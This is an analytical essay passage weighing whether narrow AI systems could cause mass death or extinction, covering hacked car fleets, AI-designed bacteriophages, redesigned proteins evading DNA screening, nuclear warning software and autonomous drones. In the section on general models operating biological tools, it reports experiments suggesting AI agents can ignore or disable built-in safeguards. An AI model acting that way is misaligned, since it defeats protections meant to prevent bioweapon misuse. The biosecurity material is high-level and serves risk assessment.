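Since 2016 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has opened almost 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which driver assistance was in use or suspected, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

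*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths, based on NHTSA filings with many details blacked out. An engaged system was not necessarily at fault. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

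By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. Miles driven by an old version of the software are weak evidence about a new one, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing.

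Even a perfect crash record would be little help in estimating the worst case. Crash statistics cover crashes that happen one at a time, and a fleet could be safer than human drivers every day for ten years and still be vulnerable to a single attack on all its vehicles.

### Two estimates from 2019

Before robotaxis were common, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, studied what would happen to traffic if hackers suddenly stopped many internet-connected cars at once. The team, mostly physicists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, simulated a three-lane road on which cars followed and overtook each other by standard rules, then stopped a random share of them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the simulations.

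The explanation is geometric. Two dead cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than about 14 metres apart, because no other car can weave between them. The chance that a road is blocked is

P = 1 − (1 − q^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ), with q = (s/L)(2 − s/L),

where ℓ is the number of lanes, n the number of disabled cars in each lane, L the length of the road and s the 14-metre gap. Take one kilometre of two-lane road with six disabled cars in each lane. There are 36 ways to pair a car in one lane with a car in the other, and each pair has a 2.8% chance of blocking the road. The chance that at least one pair does so is about 64%.

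Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, or about 30% of the cars in moderate traffic, the street network broke into disconnected pieces, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. The four largest carmakers each accounted for roughly 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. A rush-hour attack on one of these carmakers would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the network, and an attack on two would have a more than 95% chance.

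The formula also matched recorded positions of real vehicles on roads, but nobody has seen a whole city blocked this way, so the Manhattan result is untested. The formula measures blocked streets, not deaths. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars, more than 95% of Manhattan's street links stayed open in the model. Waymo's 829 cars in San Francisco were well below that number, though the two cities differ, and a few badly placed cars were still enough to delay an ambulance.

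*Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, estimated deaths from an attack on ordinary connected cars with human drivers. It drew on unnamed people in the car industry and argued for a 50-cent switch to disconnect each car from the internet. The report assumed an attack at the busiest time of day, when about 19 million vehicles, or 7% of the US fleet, are on the road. It also assumed that malware had infected 80% of the vulnerable cars, that 80% of the infected cars on the road would crash, and that one crash in 200 would kill someone. These assumptions give one death for every 4,500 vulnerable cars, parked or moving.

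The group then raised the rate to one death per 1,000 affected cars, to allow for malicious intent and overwhelmed emergency services. At that rate, about 3 million affected cars, roughly what a top carmaker sells in the US in a year, would cause 3,000 deaths. The higher rate is a guess, and the group acknowledged that these effects are hard to predict. If only 7% of the affected cars are moving, the rate implies that about 1.4% of those moving cars cause a death.

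Both estimates are old, and the group behind the second was campaigning for a remedy. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan are newer evidence about fleets, but they were accidents, so we can't use them to estimate how many people a deliberate attack would kill.

### Calculating an upper bound

The calculation itself is one line:

deaths = cars that fail together × share moving × deaths per moving car.

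Suppose 5 million connected cars fail at the same time, 5% of them are moving, and 1% of the moving cars each cause one death. That would kill 2,500 people. If every moving car instead killed two people, the death toll would be 500,000, or about 0.006% of a world population of 8.2 billion.

Five million is only a round number. The 2.88 million Teslas in the NHTSA investigation better represent a large real fleet, and Waymo's 4,488 cars represent a fleet of driverless taxis. The table also includes an extreme case in which all the world's vehicles (assumed to number 1.5 billion) run the same software.

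| Case | Share moving | Deaths per moving car | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fleet | 100% | 2 | 9,000 | 0.0001% |
| Teslas under investigation | 5% | 0.01 | 1,400 | 0.00002% |
| The same, with Consumer Watchdog's rates | 7% | 0.014 | 2,800 | 0.00003% |
| The same, with two deaths per moving car | 7% | 2 | 400,000 | 0.005% |
| The same, with every car moving | 100% | 2 | 5.8 million | 0.07% |
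| Every vehicle in the world | 7% | 2 | 210 million | 2.6% |

The estimate depends most on the number of deaths per moving car, which is also its least certain input. An average of two is almost certainly far too high. One vehicle in a dense crowd can kill dozens of people, but most cars are nowhere near a crowd, and most crashes kill nobody. Two deaths per car is 400 times Consumer Watchdog's figure of one death per 200 crashes.

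No plausible change to these assumptions would make collisions an extinction risk. To kill everyone on Earth, each of the 144,000 Teslas moving in the 5% case would have to kill about 57,000 people. Even if every vehicle in the world were compromised, each one that was moving would have to kill 78. The attack would also be hard to repeat, because people would stop getting into their cars and stay away from the roads.

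The disasters in the middle rows would be among the worst in modern history, but they would not be existential. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, so the 400,000 deaths in the fourth row would equal several months of that toll in one afternoon.

### What could break the bound

The bound assumes that people die because a car hits something. It fails if the cars cause deaths in some other way, because the death toll then does not depend on the number of cars.

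The most realistic example is robotaxis blocking emergency services. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could obstruct responders during an earthquake, flood or fire. The San Francisco power outage also knocked out mobile networks, which remote assistance depends on. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem", the autonomous-vehicle researcher Philip Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In such a disaster, the number of deaths would depend mostly on how many people needed rescuing. Stalled robotaxis could add many deaths in the affected city, but they couldn't spread the disaster to the rest of the world.

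A long shutdown could be worse. Consumer Watchdog thought it could take months to make hundreds of millions of connected cars safe after an attack, crippling the transport of food and other necessities. Robotaxis carry very little of a country's food, so this concern applies much more to lorries than to the products considered here.

A car attack could most plausibly lead to something close to extinction by starting a war. Consumer Watchdog also suggested that an attack could do this, and that a clever hacker could make it look like somebody else's work. If nuclear powers were involved, the death toll would not depend on the number of cars. But the cars would be one possible trigger among many, so they would add to the risk only as much as they made war more likely. That increase is probably small, because states have so many other ways to provoke each other.

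The bound also depends on the software controlling only cars. Tesla is already adapting its driving model for a humanoid robot. If one network ran cars, lorries, warehouse robots and household machines, a single compromise could reach far more machines. Some of them could do things that no car can, such as stopping a person from reaching the off switch. That network would no longer be narrow, and we would have to estimate its direct harm again from the beginning.

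### Whether extinction is the wrong measure

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that almost any product looks acceptable when measured against extinction. In June 2026 a Tesla, reportedly using driver assistance, hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Her family would not be comforted to hear that the software can't end the human race. Cigarettes and asbestos can't either, and both have killed millions of people.

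The objection is right about whether a car should be on the road. That decision requires knowing how many deaths and injuries the software causes per mile, how this compares with human drivers, and who bears the risk. If Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes holds up, keeping its cars off the road also leads to deaths. Reimer sets a higher standard, and told Sataua that robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers as they expand.

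Extinction is the right measure for deciding whether driving software needs the kind of controls that people propose for systems that might kill everyone. On direct harm alone, it doesn't need them, but the possibility of 3,000 deaths in one afternoon is reason enough for precautions. Koopman and another researcher, Missy Cummings, want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to show they can handle large-scale failures. Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks in a city, each serving 5% of the cars, they estimate a less than 10% chance that an attack on one of them would break up the city's street network.

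## Checking for narrow systems that could cause mass death

A car can only kill the people it hits, so the number of cars limits the harm. Some narrow systems deal with hazards that have no such limit. A virus makes copies of itself, and a false missile warning could start a war that kills people on every continent. If a narrow product can contribute to human extinction at all, it will most likely be through this kind of hazard.

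### Whether the danger requires general AI

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions could develop a new bioweapon using only a model with powerful biological abilities. The article predicts that, because AI has improved unevenly, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in everything else. It acknowledges, however, that loss of control over AI depends on general intelligence.

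By contrast, the introduction to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that "narrow and task-specific systems do not carry". The survey covers laws and policies, not what narrow systems can do, so this claim is a background assumption and not a finding. The paper cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in support, but that report also warns about specialised biological tools.

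Part of the disagreement is about which systems count as narrow. One of Transformer's examples is the emotional influence of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. A dangerous skill in a chatbot shows that AI can do harm before it matches humans at everything, but it doesn't show that a system with only one skill is dangerous. Schwab and colleagues could reply that the large biological models are general-purpose, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says of AlphaFold 3. Their claim would then be true, but "general-purpose" would include software that works only on biology and can't answer a question in English.

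Transformer's examples also differ greatly in scale. A dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, could make a district uninhabitable. Biology is the better test of whether a narrow system could cause mass death, because pathogens multiply and radioactive contamination doesn't.

### What biological design tools do

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* defines these models as those trained on large amounts of biological data or able to manipulate such data meaningfully. Biological design tools are models that predict or propose proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly explains in words what people have already written down, a design tool takes in a sequence or a shape and returns new sequences or scores, usually through code that only a specialist can run and interpret.

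The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes between lowering the barriers to entry, which lets more people do what experts can already do, and raising the ceiling of harm, which lets experts do things that nobody could do before (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026). Chatbots mainly threaten to lower the barriers, while design tools could raise the ceiling. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that design tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need separate policies. A 2023 US executive order treated biological models separately, with a compute threshold a thousand times lower than the general one.

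### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration of what these tools can do. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect only bacteria, and doctors hope to use them against antibiotic-resistant infections. The team used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text.

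The team chose ΦX174 as a template, a small virus with 11 genes that biologists have studied for decades. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes, and the team used software to pick out the most promising. It then had nearly 300 made and tested them on a harmless strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Sixteen produced working viruses. A mixture of these quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses failed to.

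This is strong evidence that a system doesn't have to be general to help make a virus, since Evo can't hold a conversation or plan a project. But people still did most of the work, including choosing the template, setting the filters and running the laboratory. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), the makers' own account, reports that they tested 285 designs, so about 1 in 18 succeeded. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Jackson, who researches phage therapy at Waikato University, notes that half of the working viruses had picked up mutations, so natural evolution had probably helped to finish the designs.

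Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist quoted on the same page, rates the risk below that of ordinary language models because a laboratory has to test each genome. That would slow an attacker down, though a well-equipped team can test hundreds of designs, as this one did. It is more reassuring that the viruses can't infect people. Designing a virus that spreads among humans would be much harder than designing a tiny one that infects bacteria, and nobody has a harmless way to check whether such a design works.

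The developers also left human viruses out of Evo's training data, and Arc Institute states that the model therefore cannot generate their sequences. The Frontier Model Forum warns that further training could partly restore what developers remove in this way. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports on a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who write that nobody should use such data to generate genomes of pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants. They add that the ability to compose viral genomes now exists, but "the governance to safely steer it does not".

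### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies, many of which check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether AI could defeat these checks. They used design tools to rewrite hazardous proteins so that the sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins would probably keep their shape. The tools produced more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

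Some of the screening tools failed to catch the variants reliably. The researchers worked with the tools' suppliers on fixes before publishing the results in Science as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). After the fixes, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which variants were likely to work, and did not make the proteins.

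A later experiment, which Wittmann also worked on, did make proteins, using harmless ones as stand-ins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cite it as evidence that current design tools may not be good enough to change a protein beyond recognition while keeping it working. They also tested four updated screening tools on harder cases and conclude that the tools hold up against widely used design software. They expect this to change as design software improves. Screening that predicts what a sequence does, instead of checking what it resembles, isn't ready for use.

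Even a complete failure of screening would not by itself threaten humanity. Many of the proteins that worry screeners are toxins, which don't copy themselves and so can harm only the people they reach. A protein can contribute to a pandemic only as part of a virus or other organism that spreads.

### How many tools are worrying

RAND, a US research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to rate the whole field of AI-enabled biological tools. Their index identified more than 1,100 released since 2019, according to Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the ratings for 57 of the most advanced. Thirteen were Red, meaning high concern, 15 were Amber, meaning that each needed a closer look, and 29 were neither.

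*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says that 23% of leading tools have high misuse potential, which appears to be the same result expressed as a percentage. It adds that 61.5% of those were fully open source, which would be eight of the 13. Only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

The ratings describe what a tool could contribute to misuse, but not how likely somebody is to use it to start an outbreak or how many people would die. They still show why it's a mistake to treat biological AI as a single category, since an assessor who applied the same controls to all 1,100 tools would spend most of the effort on harmless ones.

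### What stands between a design and an outbreak

*Protein design, generative AI and biological security* argues that design software poses no risk until somebody produces the proteins. Harvard's Belfer Center similarly attributes the risk across the whole field to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing.

A tool that helps with only one step of an attack can still make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a group must succeed at four steps (design, materials, laboratory work and release) and has a 10% chance at each. If the steps are independent, its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. A tool that makes the design step certain raises that to 1 in 1,000, which is still low but ten times higher. If the group already had a 90% chance at the design step, the same tool would add very little. Real steps aren't independent, because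 a group that is good at one is often good at the others, so the true numbers would be different. But the example still shows why people can agree that laboratory work is a serious obstacle and disagree about whether the tool matters.

The best evidence on laboratory work is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on producing a virus. They assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the models ran without their usual biology safety filters.

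Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few finishers the trial could have missed a real effect. The language-model group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

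Language models did not give novices the skills of virologists in the 2025 trial. Because the trial only tested novices using language models, it provides little evidence about whether specialised design tools increase the maximum harm that experts could cause. The models are also well over a year old, so researchers would have to repeat the trial with current ones before anyone could rely on its results for today's products.

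Governments can also make the other steps harder. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND has proposed nine measures, including disrupting access to the materials and protecting sensitive tools and datasets. RAND also considers good public health a deterrent, since an attack on a well-prepared country would achieve less.

### General models that operate specialised tools

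The need for a specialist operator used to be one of the main protections around design tools. To test whether general models could take the specialist's place, Lee and colleagues gave seven frontier language models the ability to browse the web and run software, then asked them to choose the right biological tool for a job. Many scored close to 80% on plain questions about what each tool does. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project.

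The researchers then had the models operate two specialised tools. The models often succeeded, but few did so every time, and many of the failures came from mishandling data. Models whose developers keep the weights private frequently refused, especially when a task involved viruses. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help. The tasks covered only early steps in using a tool, which is far short of designing a pathogen.

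Combining a narrow design tool with a language model weakens the distinction between narrow and general systems without removing it. The tool is still narrow, but the combination is a general-purpose system that a novice can instruct in English. If the combination can do something dangerous that neither part could do alone, taking away either part would remove that ability. Each part therefore has a large counterfactual contribution, and the danger can't be attributed to only one of them.

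Schwab and colleagues could fairly argue that the general model is what lets a novice use the tool, but an expert doesn't need that help, and for an expert the narrow tool may matter more. An assessor should therefore test a design tool together with the best general model that could operate it, and repeat the test as better models come out. The Frontier Model Forum reports experiments suggesting that AI agents can ignore or disable safeguards built into such tools, so those safeguards may not be enough.

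### How close a pandemic could come to extinction

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, ran an exercise for senior leaders at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. NTI's *safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes the fictional scenario, in which extremists use AI to engineer a virus that infects 850 million people and kills 60 million, about 7% of those infected and 0.7% of humanity. If the virus infected everyone on Earth and killed the same share of those infected, about 580 million people would die and more than 7.6 billion would survive.

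These numbers come from an exercise and are not a forecast. NTI's *statement on biosecurity risks* warns that an engineered agent could be as damaging as COVID-19 "or potentially much worse", but gives no estimate of how much worse. To cause extinction directly, a disease would have to reach almost every community, including isolated ones, and kill almost everyone before quarantine or medicine could stop it. The virus experiment and the protein studies fall far short of showing that AI can design such a disease.

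The arithmetic that rules out extinction for cars doesn't work for biological design tools, because we can't estimate how far a disease would spread from the number of tools. These tools could plausibly contribute to mass death, and their contribution to extinction risk is probably small but hard to bound.

### Nuclear warning and command

Nuclear weapons can already cause mass death, so the concern is how software could lead someone to use them. Early-warning software has the narrow task of distinguishing missile launches from everything else in satellite and radar signals. If it mistakes something harmless for an attack, officers pass the warning to a leader who may have only minutes to respond. The leader could then order a nuclear strike in retaliation for an attack that never happened.

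False alarms happened long before modern AI. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet strike. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because sunlight had reflected off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. A program that only recognises launches can't use common sense to check its results, so its narrowness makes it more dangerous.

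Most of the danger comes from the authority people give the software. A classifier that would be harmless in a weather service becomes dangerous when its output goes to a nuclear commander, and more dangerous still if a launch can follow without anyone's approval. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with Perimeter, a system designed to let a small crew launch a counterattack if the country's leaders were dead. Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person has the time and confidence to disagree. Someone who has seen the software be right for ten years may approve what it recommends without questioning it.

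Software can also raise the risk of nuclear war without having any authority over weapons. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in a 2018 RAND report, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, that AI might make hidden missile launchers easier to track. A country that feared losing its missiles in a first strike might be tempted to use them early, even if the tracking software didn't work.

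Current policy consists mostly of promises. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is narrower because it covers only the decision itself, which a person could still base on a machine's mistaken warning. Neither promise included a way to check compliance.

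A nuclear war could kill far more people than NTI's pandemic. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in Nature Food in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mainly through famine as soot blocked sunlight and crops failed. Other researchers dispute how much soot would rise high enough to have this effect. Even on the high estimate, billions might survive, so the war would be existential only if the survivors never recovered or if it led to something worse. Warning software would add to this risk only to the extent that it made war more likely.

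### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human approval. It may need little more than navigation and the kind of image recognition that driving software uses to avoid people. Guidance software for a small drone can therefore be narrow and still be designed to kill.

Its direct harm is easier to bound than a pandemic's:

deaths = weapons launched × share that hit × deaths per hit.

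Small autonomous drones could cause mass death. In a hypothetical attack with a million drones, if 10% of them each killed one person, 100,000 people would die. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long warned about this, because autonomous weapons don't each need a human operator, so a few people could launch an attack that once took an army. But small drones alone are not an extinction risk, because killing all 8.2 billion people at the same rate would take 82 billion drones, and survivors would take shelter.

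Autonomous weapons could still contribute to an existential catastrophe by starting a larger war. If two countries let their weapons respond to each other automatically, a mistake could lead to an exchange of fire before commanders understood it, and between nuclear powers that might escalate further. Autonomous weapons could also make a tyranny much harder to overthrow, even without mass death. Rulers have always needed soldiers who obey, and soldiers sometimes refuse. An army of obedient machines would remove that check. Both possibilities depend on political decisions at least as much as on how capable the software is.

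The danger from a state's weapons again depends mostly on how much authority they have to attack on their own, because the state can require a person to approve each attack. A terrorist group can let its drones fire at whatever they recognise, so the danger from its weapons depends more on the availability of capable software and cheap hardware than on any rule about human control.

Policy on autonomous weapons is weaker than the promises about nuclear weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't ban them. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to three for further talks, but its resolutions aren't binding.

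### Questions to ask of any narrow product

An assessor can find most of the products that need a closer look with four questions:

1. **What hazard does it touch?** The worst ones either spread by themselves, like a virus, or set off something much larger, like a war.
2. **Who can use it?** Anyone can copy an open model, and its developer can't take it back. A military system has fewer users, but they may control far more dangerous equipment.
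3. **What else is needed?** The assessor should count the materials, skills and permissions that remain, and ask whether a general model could now supply any of them.
4. **How far could the harm spread?** This means estimating deaths separately from the chance that humanity would never recover.

| Product | Hazard | Users | What else is needed | Furthest plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | Wrong diagnoses | Hospitals | Doctors who follow them | Patients of the hospitals using it |
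| Driving software | Collisions | Operators, or an intruder | Many moving cars failing together | Thousands of deaths, possibly far more |
| Open genome-design model | Disease | Anyone with the skill or a capable AI agent | Materials, laboratory work, testing | A pandemic, with no firm upper limit |
| Missile-warning software | Nuclear war | A few states | A leader who believes the warning | Billions of deaths |
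| Drone guidance | Attacks on people | Armies, possibly small groups | Large numbers of drones | Mass death, or more if it starts a nuclear war |

The answers apply to a product in a particular setting, so they can change even when the software doesn't. Missile-warning software would need a new assessment if a government connected it to a launch system. Software that reads X-rays would also need one if its maker retrained it to design proteins.

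## Tracing slow and combined harm from many narrow systems

Several researchers argue that AI products could contribute indirectly to an existential catastrophe, or that many products together could do harm that none could do alone. For example, the software that chooses which posts people see could make a society worse at coping with a pandemic or a nuclear crisis that had another cause. The researchers differ widely in how capable they assume AI to be, and some of their arguments apply only to systems that are no longer narrow.

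### Hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures

The simplest version borrows from disaster research. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter that first appeared as an article in 2018, write existential risk as a product of three things:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an outside danger, such as an earthquake. A vulnerability is a weakness in the society it hits, such as poorly constructed buildings. Exposure is the contact between the two, so a city of weak buildings far from any fault line is in little danger. Because these three factors multiply, a moderate hazard can harm a fragile society as much as a severe hazard harms a robust one. Liu and colleagues think research on existential risk has focused too much on hazards.

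Narrow AI can change any of the terms, in either direction. Surveillance software might help the authorities catch someone engineering a pathogen, which would make that hazard less likely. The same software could help a dictatorship find its opponents, or weaken deterrence by revealing where a rival state hides its nuclear missiles. Liu and colleagues also worry about unemployment and automated propaganda. Neither is a catastrophe, but both could leave people so distrustful that governments regulate badly and stop cooperating with each other. The chapter lists distrust of the authorities as a vulnerability because it weakens the response to disasters.

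None of this requires general intelligence. The equation helps organise the problem, but nobody has measured its terms for civilisation as a whole.

### AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes a similar argument about AI that already existed at the time. The paper takes the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond, even if it cannot cause one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which could push the countries involved to build and use worse weapons.

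They describe several routes from AI to existential risk. Competition over AI could raise tension between nuclear states. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. Recommendation systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see, could polarise the public and spread falsehoods, making it harder for people to act together against a pandemic or climate change.

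This argument may apply too widely. The printing press, radio and email have all influenced politics, so each could worsen someone's response to a disaster. Nearly any influential technology is a risk factor in this sense. Many also reduce risk, as when a feed that spreads vaccine rumours also helps people find a clinic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they are not assessing the net effect. We therefore learn little from calling a product a risk factor until someone estimates how much risk it adds that would not exist without it, and subtracts the benefits.

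We can shorten the list by asking how a social harm could become permanent. The most likely ways are a tyranny that nobody can overthrow and a war between great powers. Addictive apps are a common worry, but they contribute little to either. Most people avoid heroin because they know what it does, and they could learn to avoid harmful apps too, so addiction looks more like a public health problem than a threat to humanity's future. Economic inequality is harder to rule out. Slavery ended even though enslaved people had very little power, and poorer people can press for a larger share of wealth as long as they keep their votes. Inequality becomes much more dangerous if it helps a small group take permanent political control.

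Manipulation is harder to dismiss, because narrow AI is unusually well suited to persuasion. A company can keep collecting feedback on what persuades people, and human psychology changes slowly enough that old data stays useful.

### From a social media feed to a failed pandemic response

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument about recommendation systems is the best one to test, because researchers have run experiments on where it starts. Written out in full, it has five links:

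| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A recommendation system changes people's political opinions | Measured |
| Over several years, it makes them more hostile to opponents and less trusting of health authorities | Plausible, with partial measurements for hostility |
| Distrustful people ignore quarantines and refuse vaccines, so a disease spreads further | Plausible, with supporting correlations |
| The disease kills so many people that societies collapse | Conjectural |
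| The survivors never recover | Conjectural |

The best evidence on opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026; user count from Nature Asia, *Social sciences*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people use X more and moved their political opinions in a conservative direction.

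Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had switched the algorithm off and found no political effects. The X experiment suggests a reason. People began following new accounts while the algorithm was on and kept following them after it was switched off, according to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works. A test that begins by switching an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had.

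This evidence is unusually good because the chronological feed shows what would have happened without the algorithm. But the chain depends on hostility and distrust, not on whether opinions move left or right. The university reports strong effects on views about current issues and none on which party people identified with. An online summary, also titled *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, adds that affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters) didn't change either. The summary is a weak source, but if it is right, X's algorithm didn't produce the effect that matters most here, at least within seven weeks.

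A different experiment did change hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used language models to find hostile partisan posts in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers, then showed people more or fewer of them for ten days. Changing the ranking altered how people felt about their political opponents (affective polarisation), and hostile posts made people sadder and angrier immediately after they saw them. The researchers chose this ranking themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a company's ordinary ranking has the same effect. It also doesn't show that the effect lasts.

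Neither experiment was about trust in health authorities, so that step is still only a reasonable guess. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that much of the misinformation about COVID-19 spread through social media. There is also some evidence that trust matters once a disease arrives. A 2022 Lancet study by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other more. Countries differ in many other ways, so trust may not explain the whole difference.

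The last step in this chain is the weakest. During COVID-19 many people refused vaccines, and civilisation carried on. For the feed to make an existential difference, a disease would have to be severe enough to end civilisation if people failed to cooperate, yet slow or mild enough for cooperation to stop it. Many diseases would fall outside that range. People might also cooperate more if the danger were obvious. Someone who ignored a virus that killed fewer than one in a hundred of those infected would probably stay at home to avoid one that killed half.

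An example with invented numbers shows how much these last steps matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a disease that could end civilisation unless people contain it, a 20% chance that they fail, and a 10% chance that the survivors never recover. The existential risk is then 1 in 5,000. If recommendation systems raise the chance of failure from 20% to 22%, they add another 1 in 50,000, increasing the risk from this source by a tenth. That increase is worth preventing, but it is small, and its size depends almost entirely on two guesses about what happens after containment fails.

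A similar scenario involves a nuclear crisis instead of a pandemic. The feed would make voters angrier at a foreign country, and a leader who feared looking weak might then refuse to back down. This scenario requires fewer people to change their behaviour, but it is even harder to test because there have been so few nuclear crises.

### The same chain with driving software

Driving software doesn't choose what anyone reads, so the link with the best evidence doesn't apply to it. It would have to weaken society in some other way, and there are at least three candidates.

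The first is unemployment. Some drivers who lose their jobs would probably blame the government, trust it less and ignore its advice in a pandemic. But people who drive for a living are only a few per cent of American workers, and some would find other jobs, so the effect on the country's response would be hard to detect.

Driverless cars could also be used for surveillance, because they film the streets they use. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a precedent in Amazon's Ring, a doorbell-camera company that had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments. But a government that already has street cameras and phone records would learn little more from cars. A government that controlled the cars might refuse to let them take people to a protest, which would be more worrying if most people had no other way to travel. This is conjecture about a future transport system, and the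 government would need many other means of control to stay in power permanently.

Dependence is the most direct route. If one company's software drove most delivery vehicles, a fleet-wide failure during a pandemic could hold up food and medicine. Liu and colleagues treat such uniformity as a vulnerability, as when farms everywhere grow the same few crops. Like a long shutdown after an attack, a failure of this kind is mainly a concern for lorries, and only if driverless ones became so common that human drivers couldn't replace them in an emergency.

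Driving software might also help. Driverless deliveries would let more people stay at home during an outbreak, and fewer crashes would leave more hospital beds free. We can't say whether the software's overall effect on a pandemic would be good or bad, let alone whether it would make the difference between recovery and collapse.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

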